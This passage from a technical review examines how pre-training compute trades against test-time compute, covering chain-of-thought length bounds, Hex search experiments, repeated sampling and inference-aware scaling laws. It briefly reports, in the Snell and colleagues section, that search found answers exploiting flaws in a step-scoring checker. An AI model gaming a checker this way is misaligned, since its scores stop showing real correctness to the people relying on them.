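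| As any polynomial of the input | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Depends on the problem |

The table describes what some transformer could do with ideal parameters, and a real model may need more steps or never learn the method. Some problems may also need fewer steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an ordinary computer can reproduce t written steps in time that grows roughly with the square of t. Because each token can draw on everything before it, their result does not rule out a million-token chain doing the work of a trillion elementary operations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that written steps helped most in transformers with few layers, which is consistent with depth and written steps partly replacing each other.

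### How short the reasoning can be

Amiri and colleagues later proved minimum reasoning lengths for particular problems. They study an idealised transformer in which each attention head, the component that looks back at earlier text, reads only one earlier token at a time. They show that if the reasoning is short compared with the input, fixing some of the input is enough to determine the answer, whatever the rest contains. This is impossible when the task is to tell whether the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s is even or odd, because changing any digit changes the answer. The reasoning must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input. The same holds for multiplying numbers, finding the median of a list and deciding whether a path connects two points. They also prove that any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory requires either no written steps or a number proportional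 to the input.

Attention in real transformers is less restricted, and some transformers can in principle tell even from odd in one pass. In practice, networks rarely learn to do this on long inputs, so the minimum number of tokens for this task is partly a result of training.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, reached similar bounds from a different idealisation, in which only a limited amount of information can pass from earlier to later text each time the model produces a token. They proved that the length of the reasoning must grow in proportion to the length of the input for three problems: deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros, finding three numbers that add up to a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a path exists. The proofs show that if the chain is too short, two inputs with different answers can give the model identical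 information at every step, so it must get one of them wrong.

They then gave these problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with 500 examples at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. On easy tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, the model used far fewer tokens, and the count often stopped growing.

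GPT-5.2 also used many more tokens than it needed. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off its hidden reasoning and asked it to work in exactly 200 words, it still solved the largest examples of the number-matching and path problems almost perfectly. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found a similar threshold on ordinary benchmark questions. Models tended to solve a problem if their reasoning exceeded a certain length and fail otherwise, however the prompt asked them to be brief.

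Even when the minimum number of tokens provably grows with the input, a stronger model can need fewer tokens than a weaker one. If it does three steps per token where the weaker model does one, it needs a third of the tokens at every input size, but the saving stays at a factor of three however long the problem gets. Networks that loop through the same layers several times can also do more serial work per token, but a fixed number of loops only raises the limit on that work and doesn't remove it.

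### Reasoning as a search over skills

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* offers a model that puts numbers on the relationship between skill and length. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step the language model tries one skill and writes a fixed number of tokens, ω. It picks the right skill with probability ι, which ranges from a random guess among the relevant skills to certainty, and applies it correctly with probability p. Each step therefore succeeds with probability q = ι × p. A failed step wastes tokens but does not undo earlier progress, and the text never becomes too long for the model to handle. The expected number of tokens is then

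ω × m / q

At 25 tokens per step, a task with 5 skills and q = 0.2 takes 625 tokens on average, and one with 100 skills and q = 0.05 takes 50,000. The theory converts tokens into compute with the 2N rule and an extra term for attention to earlier text. Accuracy within a budget of T steps is the probability of at least m successes in T tries. If the budget allows no failures, accuracy is q^m, which is 36% in the 50-step example. Five spare steps raise that to above 99%.

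In this model, the number of tokens is inversely proportional to q, the chance of success at each step, so doubling q halves the number of tokens. A stronger language model can cut tokens by at most a factor of 1/q, where q is the weaker model's chance of success, because even a perfect one has to take all m steps. A compute-optimal language model with ten times the training compute must cut tokens by more than a factor of about 3.2 to use less compute per answer. This is possible only if the weaker model succeeds on fewer than about 32% of its steps, so the extra training reduces compute per answer only on tasks that are hard for the weaker model.

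Accuracy at a fixed budget can be a misleading measure of these savings. On a task with 50 skills and a budget of 100 steps, accuracy is 3% at q = 0.4, 54% at q = 0.5 and 98% at q = 0.6. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 44 percentage points of accuracy, but with no limit on length it would reduce the average number of steps only from 100 to 83.

Longer reasoning can also make better training more valuable. Raising a model's chance of applying a skill correctly from 1% to 2% adds one percentage point to its accuracy on a single try, but with 50 tries it raises accuracy from 39% to 64%. This effect disappears once the chance of success on a single try reaches 50%.

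The theory links skills to pre-training in two ways. First, the model's chance of applying a skill correctly rises along an S-shaped curve as its loss falls. A small fall in loss then reduces the number of tokens by a percentage proportional to the share of attempts that still fail, so the savings shrink as the model improves. Second, skills form a hierarchy in which advanced skills combine several basic ones. If each advanced skill replaces four basic ones, a task that takes 48 basic steps takes 12 advanced ones.

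The theory is probably too optimistic about this hierarchy. It assumes that an advanced skill takes as many tokens as a basic one, however much serial work it contains, whereas results on transformers show that a single pass can do only so much serial work. The supporting evidence is also limited. The theory reproduces the rise in accuracy on a mathematics competition with the logarithm of tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but it does so with rounded parameters chosen to look plausible, so other theories might fit equally well.

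### Predictions that experiments can test

Together, the theories predict that the saving from stronger pre-training will vary greatly between problems.

| Type of problem | What the weaker model's tokens go on | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions and short, standard problems | Deriving what a stronger model can recall or do at once | Large, up to the whole chain |
| Long problems with frequent mistakes | Failed steps and new attempts | Large at first, then shrinking as mistakes become rare |
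| Long serial problems with few mistakes | Steps that each depend on the one before | Small, and at most a constant factor |

A useful test would be to give two base models the same serial problem at many sizes and plot the tokens each needs for equal accuracy. If the stronger model only does more steps per token, both lines will rise in proportion to the problem's size, but the stronger model's line will be less steep. If it mainly avoids restarts, the gap will widen faster than the problem grows. Comparing a deeper model with one that keeps the original depth but is trained on more text would show whether the extra layers matter. Most popular benchmarks are unsuitable for these tests because they mix different kinds of problem and don't let testers vary the size.

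Some evidence already supports the distinction between serial problems and others. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped only on inherently serial benchmarks, not on those that a network can solve in parallel. The fourteenfold saving in MIRI's comparison came from GPQA Diamond, where knowledge of science matters a lot, so the theory gives no reason to expect as large a saving on long calculations.

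## Experiments on search and repeated sampling

The theories don't predict the size of the exchange rate, so it has to be measured. The first experiment to measure one used the board game Hex instead of text. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells, using DeepMind's AlphaZero method, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself.

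### Tree search in Hex

An AlphaZero network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations, in which each node is a position. It extends the lines that look promising, then plays the move the search selects. The program plays better with search than the network does alone, so it can train the network on games played with search. Each node takes one pass through the network, so the compute for a move grows in proportion to the number of nodes. A user can change that number after training without changing the network.

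The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training, played the snapshots against each other for 1,024 games per pair, and converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A rating of zero meant perfect play, which an older program, MoHex, can manage on boards up to 9 × 9. Every search during training used 64 nodes. To measure the trade-off between training and test-time compute, Jones let snapshots for the 9 × 9 board play with between 1 and 512 nodes per search.

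A network trained with ten times more compute needed about a fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same rating, until the search had shrunk to a single node. If two networks use the same compute per node, one with a tenth of the training compute needs about 150 nodes to match the other's 10. Each order of magnitude of training compute therefore replaces about 1.2 orders of magnitude of search, which under Erdil's rule would give training about 54% of the total compute. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones suggests that this is because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

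Villalobos and Atkinson, who wrote Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), repeated and extended the experiment. They found that the rate depends on how well the program plays. They fitted the formula

Elo = E + σ(log C) + σ(log M)

where C is training compute, M is the number of nodes, E is a constant and each σ is an S-shaped curve with its own parameters. The curves come from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which had already used them to extrapolate Jones's search results accurately. Among weak players, one order of magnitude of training replaced a little over 1.6 of search. Among strong ones, it took 1.6 orders of training to replace 1.1 of search, a rate of about 0.7. At perfect play there was nothing left to exchange.

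Under the formula, if training and search can each add at most 1,000 points, a program can reach a total of 1,000 with any mixture of the two. To reach 1,900 it needs at least 900 from each, and to reach 2,000 it needs the maximum from both, so near the top neither can make up for much of a shortage in the other. In Hex, bigger networks alone could not raise the rating past about −500, and further progress required more search nodes. Language-model benchmarks also have a ceiling, so an exchange rate measured close to 100% accuracy may reflect the ceiling more than the models.

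Nobody seems to have tested the trade-off between training compute and search nearly as thoroughly in games other than Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports Neumann and Gros's finding that playing strength rises with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago much as it does in Hex, but it cites only Jones on the trade-off with search.

### Five techniques compared

Epoch AI also looked for trade-offs between training and test-time compute outside games. For each technique, it fitted a curve to published results and measured the span, which is the range over which a developer can swap one kind of compute for the other at a rate better than six to one. The table gives the largest spans in orders of magnitude.

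| Technique | What the developer varies | Training | Inference | What happens at larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-parameter ratio | Training tokens per parameter | 1.2 | 0.7 | No change |
| Tree search | Nodes per move | 1.6 | 1.6 | Span vanishes near perfect play |
| Pruning | Share of parameters kept | About 1 | About 1 | Span grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Answers per problem | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 | Span grows |
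| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Answers per problem | 1 | 1.45 | No change |
| Chain of thought | Whether the model reasons in writing | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

The rows are hard to compare because they use different models and tasks. The first uses the Chinchilla scaling law for text, tree search uses Hex, pruning uses image classifiers, and repeated sampling uses programming problems. The first two techniques in the table also differ in that a developer can add search to a finished model but must train a new one to change the data-to-parameter ratio.

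Pruning reduces inference compute but requires more training compute. In the version Epoch AI studied, the developer trains a network, deletes the 20% of parameters with the smallest values, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. About ten rounds leave a tenth of the parameters. Each round trains a smaller network than the last, so the total training compute is about 4.5 times the original, not ten times. Pruning therefore cuts inference compute by an order of magnitude while increasing training compute by only about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI suspects that the largest image models were overfitted, meaning too large for their data, and doubts that harder tasks would show the same pattern.

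Chain of thought is now the most important method in the table, but its row has no numbers. In 2023 researchers could mostly just turn written reasoning on or off, which gave them only two data points, too few to fit a curve. Epoch AI's closest evidence came from Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches over lines of reasoning much as AlphaZero searches over moves. Its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes. Researchers can now measure the curve for chain of thought by varying effort settings and token budgets.

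### When a program can check the answer

The largest spans in the table come from tasks where a program can easily check answers, such as programming problems with automatic tests or formal proofs that a proof checker can verify. A developer can then generate a million answers and needs only one to be right, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. When checking is difficult, someone has to choose a few candidates to check. Epoch AI represented this case with 10@k, the probability that at least one of ten answers selected from k is correct.

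The data for both pass@k and 10@k came from AlphaCode. Epoch AI assumed that accuracy follows an S-curve in the logarithm of the number of samples, and that the curve gets steeper as training compute grows. The curve eventually reaches 100% for pass@k, but it levels off at a lower value for 10@k because the filter does not always pick the best samples. This plateau limits the exchange to 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute.

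According to the summary, when answers are easy to check, up to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace about three orders of magnitude of training compute. This range is far longer than when answers are hard to check, but the rate is worse, since replacing each order of training compute takes two orders of inference compute instead of 1.45. The exchange therefore suits a small number of valuable problems. Suppose a model takes 10²⁴ operations to train and 10¹⁴ per answer. If the developer instead used 10²¹ for training and 10²⁰ per answer, total compute would fall only if the model answered fewer than about 10,000 questions.

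Epoch AI has low confidence in the estimate of six orders of magnitude because it extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and because results from Minerva, Google's mathematics model, levelled off even under pass@k.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Within a family, the curves of pass@k against the logarithm of k had nearly the same shape and differed mainly by a horizontal shift. A stronger model therefore needed a roughly constant fraction of the samples that a weaker one needed to reach the same success rate, whatever that rate was. Epoch AI's fit instead assumed that stronger models have steeper curves, in which case the saving would grow as the target rises. The evidence from Brown and colleagues covers many more models.

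A larger model that needs fewer samples saves compute only if the reduction outweighs its higher compute per token. Llama 3 70B uses almost nine times as much compute per token as Llama 3 8B, so with answers of similar length it has to succeed with less than about a ninth of the samples. It nearly always did on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. On two sets of mathematics word problems and one of formal proofs, Llama 3 8B solved more problems for the same compute.

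Results on word problems probably overstate the ability of small models, because a lucky guess at the final answer counts as a solution. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on the MATH benchmark with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and it seems unlikely that it solved most of those problems by correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are much less likely to produce a program that passes its tests or a proof that passes the checker.

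Generating a correct answer and picking it out from thousands of samples are separate problems. Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 samples per question, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

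Even with a fairly good checker, accepted answers are more likely to be right when they come from a stronger model. For example, if a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, only about 1% of accepted answers are right for a model that is right once in 10,000 tries, compared with about 92% for a model that is right once in ten. Checkers can also behave differently on answers from a new model, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises measuring a checker's error rates again whenever the model that produces the answers changes. The paper also warns that a majority vote among AI judges may not converge on the truth.

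According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples per problem to match what the first AlphaCode achieved with a million. The new system had a much stronger base model, Gemini Pro, as well as better training data, two rounds of fine-tuning and a second Gemini model to rank the candidates. The report gives neither the training compute nor the compute used per sample, so the 10,000-fold reduction in samples does not show how much test-time compute a given amount of training compute saves. At a million samples per problem, the system solved 43% of 77 recent contest problems within ten submissions, but the team called it too costly to run at scale.

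### A small model with more attempts against a large one

Most questions have no program that can check the answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on 500 high-school competition problems from MATH. They spent more compute per question in two ways. In one, the model revised its own earlier answers after being fine-tuned to do so. In the other, they searched for solutions that got high scores from a checker trained to score each step.

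Neither revision nor search worked equally well on all problems. Snell and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often it succeeded. Revision helped most on easy problems, where a first attempt was usually close to right, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. On the easiest problems, too much search lowered accuracy because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the checker, some of them only a step or two long. Choosing the method to suit the difficulty gave about the same accuracy as plain sampling while using as little as a quarter of the compute. On the hardest fifth, no search method made much progress.

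They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Both models in this comparison see the same amount of training text, so the larger one needs 14 times the compute for training and 14 times for each token. If the small model is to use the same total, it can multiply its compute per answer by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where M is the ratio of sizes, 14, and R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number of pre-training tokens. The first term is what the small model saves on each token. The second spreads the saved training compute over all the answers, with the usual factor of three for training tokens.

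| R | Small model's inference compute, relative to its training | Extra compute it may use per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5% | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 26% | 63 times |
| 22 | 730% | 16 times |

At the lowest R, the small model with revisions or search beat the larger one on easy and medium problems and on some hard ones. At the highest R, it kept its lead only on the easier problems, and the larger model won on the hardest. With the OpenAI figures that Erdil started from, R is 3.6, and the small model could use about 25 times as much compute per answer. A busy commercial service is thus closer to the high-R case, where pre-training did well.

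Several design choices favoured the small model. The larger model got no extra attempts. Snell and colleagues did not count the 2,048 trial answers per problem towards the small model's compute, and they used the known solutions to sort the problems in this comparison. Because the training text was fixed, the larger model also needed an unusually large amount of compute per token. With compute-optimal training, 14 times the training compute would have required only 3.7 times the compute per token. Roberts and colleagues later let model size, training data and the number of samples vary together.

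Snell and colleagues' result on hard problems may also partly reflect the checker's failure to pick out right answers, as well as the model's inability to produce them. When Brown and colleagues sampled Llama 3 8B 10,000 times on each MATH problem, it produced a right answer to nearly all of them. The two experiments do not show how much the checker matters, because Snell and colleagues used a different model, PaLM 2, and stopped at 256 attempts.

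*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a much larger advantage for small models. In its experiments, a model with one billion parameters, given the right search strategy, beat one with 405 billion on MATH, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and R1 on MATH and on a harder competition. The best strategy again depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem. The method suits these tests well because their answers are short, and a search that relies on a separate checker also uses compute to run it.

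### Models trained to reason

Snell and colleagues had to train PaLM 2 to revise its answers, but reasoning models such as o1 and R1 already do so while they work on a problem. Tests of such models in 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with the earlier finding on easy problems. On the easy tasks in *BeyondBench* (2025), the score of OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano rose from 52% to 96% when it reasoned for longer, almost matching the full GPT-5, which scored about 97% at every setting. However, GPT-5 was so close to a perfect score that these tasks could not measure any further advantage it might have.

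Longer reasoning helps much less when the model lacks knowledge. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy, and most of the 14 models tested gained little or nothing. Epoch AI predicted this limit in 2023, when it excluded tasks that need specific facts from its general estimate.

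How the extra tokens are used can also matter. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) prolonged models' reasoning by inserting words such as "Wait". Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and running several lines of thought in parallel did better. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that the best strategy depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the budget.

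Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, compared five reasoning models with four conventional ones on eight kinds of task and found that the benefit of more inference shrank as problems got harder. They also found that repeated sampling with a perfect checker did not bring a conventional model up to the level of a reasoning model on logic puzzles that ask for values satisfying a list of constraints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26% of these puzzles with the best of five attempts, while o3-mini solved 96% with one.

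On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, GPT-4o nearly matched the best reasoning model, scoring 74% with the best of five attempts against 78% for the reasoning model's single attempt. This result means very little because GPQA questions have four options, and five random guesses with a perfect checker would score 76%.

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured accuracy against compute per question for 19 open models. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters reasoned longer and so matched the accuracy of models with 30 billion or more, while still using less compute. Accuracy stopped rising beyond a certain amount of compute, which was higher for harder benchmarks. 97% of the models used more compute on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

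On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 77%, while Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 27%. Qwen3's developers had trained that version to reason, and Gemma's had not, so most of the gap may come from post-training. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for exchanging pre-training compute for test-time tokens.

*Scale or Reason?* used one large model to answer the same questions with its reasoning on and off, then trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning scored 55%, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers scored 54%. But reasoning made answers 7 to 15 times longer, so the smaller model probably used 1.5 to 3 times as much compute per question. At equal compute, a larger model that answered directly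 was usually as good or better. Reasoning was better only on open-ended tasks and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, which suggests that a model needs a certain strength before extra tokens are a good use of compute. These models learned by imitating a stronger one, and reinforcement learning may produce more efficient reasoning.

The chess experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to varying pre-training and reinforcement learning separately. Shen, Li and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the loss after pre-training predicted how well a model did after a given amount of reinforcement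 learning, and models with more pre-training also improved faster.

Reinforcement learning steadily improved pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For all but the smallest models, it barely changed pass@16 and sometimes slightly lowered it, while more pre-training often raised it. A developer who can easily check sixteen attempts may therefore gain more from pre-training, while one whose users see a single answer has more reason to use reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found part of the same pattern outside chess. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, the versions with more pre-training scored higher after the same reinforcement learning.

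## Experiments that choose model size with inference cost included

Most of the experiments on search and repeated sampling started with trained models and varied only the compute per answer. A developer who knows in advance how heavily customers will use a model, or how many samples they will draw, can also choose the model's size and training data accordingly. Researchers have studied this choice by extending the Chinchilla scaling law.

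### What the Chinchilla formula leaves out

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

and interpreted E as the unpredictability of the text itself, A/Nᵃ as the loss that a network of limited size adds even with perfect training, and B/Dᵇ as the loss from stopping after D tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.336 and b = 0.283. The table uses them to compare four models that each take 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train, about the amount DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

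| Parameters | Training tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss | Operations per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.058 | 0.222 | 1.970 | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.092 | 0.150 | 1.932 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 40 billion | 2.45 trillion | 0.111 | 0.128 | 1.929 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.200 | 0.078 | 1.968 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |

The loss is lowest near 40 billion parameters, but it changes slowly around that point. According to the formula, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches almost the same loss as one with 280 billion after the same training compute. The two are equally good for a developer who counts only training, but the smaller one uses a fortieth of the compute per generated token.

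The 280-billion-parameter case is close to a real model, DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used about the same training compute, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned lower inference compute as an extra benefit but did not use it to choose Chinchilla's size.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. In two of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, the best model size grows roughly as the square root of training compute. In the formula from their third method, it grows slightly more slowly, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with scale. With the constants above, that ratio is about 27 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 61 for one with 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues put the likely range of the growth exponent at 0.454 to 0.455,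 but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate their fit, found such intervals implausibly narrow.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule also has a narrow aim, the lowest training loss for a given training budget. The formula does not include how many answers the model will give, or how many samples and tokens each answer will use.

### Adding expected demand

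In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Nikhil Sardana and colleagues included expected usage when choosing model size. They fixed a target loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least total compute, counting 6ND for training and 2N for each token processed in use, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The developer has to forecast usage before training starts.

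In their example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to process 2 trillion tokens at inference. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on more text, about 1.24 trillion tokens according to the formula.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
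| Operations for training | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Operations for 2 trillion tokens of use | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model uses 17% less compute in total. It takes more compute to train, but its lower inference compute offsets this after about 600 billion tokens of use. With heavier use, the best model is smaller still. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters, trains on 2.84 times as much text, and uses 28% less compute in total.

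Counting inference compute makes the best model smaller, because adding 1% to the training text raises only training compute by 1%, while adding 1% to the parameters raises both training and inference compute by 1%. When only training compute counts, the two changes lower the loss equally in the best model. If the model trains on D tokens and processes T tokens in use, the best model is the one for which 1% more parameters lower the loss 1 + T/(3D) times as much as 1% more text. The factor is 2 when training and inference take equal compute, which happens when T is three times D. If usage is negligible, the factor is 1, as in the Chinchilla rule.

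The case for small models is stronger when compute is measured in money rather than operations. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text, because they have to wait for memory. Under that assumption, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of use takes only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more. The 1% figure is the low end of the range found in a 2022 study, so the saving today may well be smaller.

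All these recommendations involve far more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues had tested, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling across this whole range, but more slowly than the formula predicted when fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model in the first table, with 2,000 tokens per parameter, would therefore probably have a loss above 1.968, and the real optimum is less extreme than the calculated one.

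Neither this analysis nor Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for overtraining accounts for differences in how many tokens the models generate. Sardana and colleagues assume that models with equal loss receive the same requests and process the same number of tokens, so in their analysis model size affects inference compute only through the compute per token.

### Train-to-Test scaling laws

Roberts and colleagues went further in April 2026 by letting the developer draw several samples per question. Their Train-to-Test scaling laws, or T² for short, look for the model size N, training tokens D and number of samples k that give the best results within two budgets:

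6ND ≤ training budget
2Nk ≤ inference budget

The inference budget is the compute for one token of output in each of the k samples. Answer length doesn't appear because every model's samples are assumed to be equally long. For the same budget, a model with a tenth of the parameters therefore gets ten times as many samples. Since the developer sets the training and inference budgets separately, the laws give the best model for a given pair of budgets, but not the best way to divide compute between them, which was the question Erdil addressed.

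The measure of performance is again pass@k. If a single sample is right with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Roberts and colleagues modelled it in two ways. In the loss version, they take the negative logarithm of pass@k on each question, average it, and fit

L(N, D, k) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᵍ

which is the Chinchilla formula with a term for sampling. With k = 1 the new term is a constant, and the original formula comes back. Putting the two budgets into this formula leaves N as the only free choice, and the loss is lowest where

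a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ + g × G/kᵍ

The left side is the benefit of a slightly larger model. The right side is the loss from training that model on less text and drawing fewer samples from it. Chinchilla's balance has the same form without the last term. Because that term is always positive, the best model is always smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal one.

The accuracy version predicts pass@k itself. It starts from the ordinary Chinchilla loss and converts that to an average accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Putting this average straight into the pass@k formula would give far too high a result. Suppose a model answers half the questions with probability 0.4 and can never answer the other half. Its average accuracy is 20%, so the formula would predict that ten samples solve 89% of the questions, but they actually solve about 50%. Roberts and colleagues therefore model how the success probability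 p varies across questions with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its average and spread both depend on the loss, and it gives an exact formula for the expected pass@k.

The researchers fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text at 12 levels of training compute up to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eighty-five came from an existing suite built to study Chinchilla scaling, and the other 21 were new models trained on many more tokens per parameter. As a check, the researchers fitted the laws to the 85 alone and predicted the new models' results. The loss version was off by 2.8% and the accuracy version by 8.4%, and both predicted better results than the overtrained models achieved. This agrees with Sardana and colleagues' finding about extra text.

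### One allocation in numbers

The eight tasks are simple because the smallest models in the suite have little ability. Four are existing benchmarks, and four are sets of 1,000 short questions that Roberts and colleagues generated with other language models. In a typical arithmetic question, the model must complete "5 minus 2 equals".

One budget allows 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and 2 × 10⁹ per output token. Chinchilla scaling gives a model with 455 million parameters for this budget, while the best overtrained model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, has 37 million. Apart from the scores, the other values in the table can be calculated from the budgets.

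| | Chinchilla choice | Best overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
| Training tokens | 9.4 billion | 115 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 21 | 3,100 |
| Operations per generated token | 9.1 × 10⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁷ |
| Samples per question | 2.2 | 27 |
| pass@k | 27.3% | 49.9% |

The small model's advantage appears on all eight tasks.

| Task | Chinchilla choice | Best overtrained model |
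|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 27.3% (455 million) | 49.9% (37 million) |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 0.30% (901 million) | 1.40% (37 million) |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.22% (611 million) | 1.20% (37 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.07% (611 million) | 0.14% (149 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 5.8% (901 million) | 14.6% (84 million) |
| Arithmetic in steps | 18.4% (901 million) | 57.9% (37 million) |
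| Everyday cause and effect | 1.4% (901 million) | 8.1% (37 million) |
| Spatial relations | 1.1% (901 million) | 6.0% (37 million) |

Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, but the scores are far below the 25% that guessing would give because the models never picked from the options. Roberts and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of the correct answer and calculated pass@k from that, assuming a perfect checker would recognise the answer among the samples.

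When the chance p that a single sample is correct is this small, 27 samples are nearly 27 times as likely as one to include a correct answer. On OpenBookQA, the 901-million-parameter model has a chance of about 0.27% per sample and gets only 1.1 samples. The 37-million-parameter model's chance per sample is about 0.05%, roughly a fifth as high, but it gets 24 times as many samples. The advantage would shrink on questions that the larger model usually gets right the first time, because extra samples cannot add much to a high score.

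The 37-million-parameter model did best on six of the eight tasks. It was also about the smallest the experiment allowed, because no model trained on more than about 120 billion tokens and a smaller one would have needed more to use the same training budget. The best size for those tasks may therefore be even smaller. However, Roberts and colleagues chose the best overtrained model by its score on the same questions used to evaluate it, which slightly inflates its result.

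### How far the optimum moves

The laws reproduce Chinchilla's recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter when every model gets one sample. When all models have the same inference budget instead, the best ratio rises to hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter at every level of training compute. A developer who followed Chinchilla's rule would sometimes get worse results from a bigger training budget, because larger models get fewer samples.

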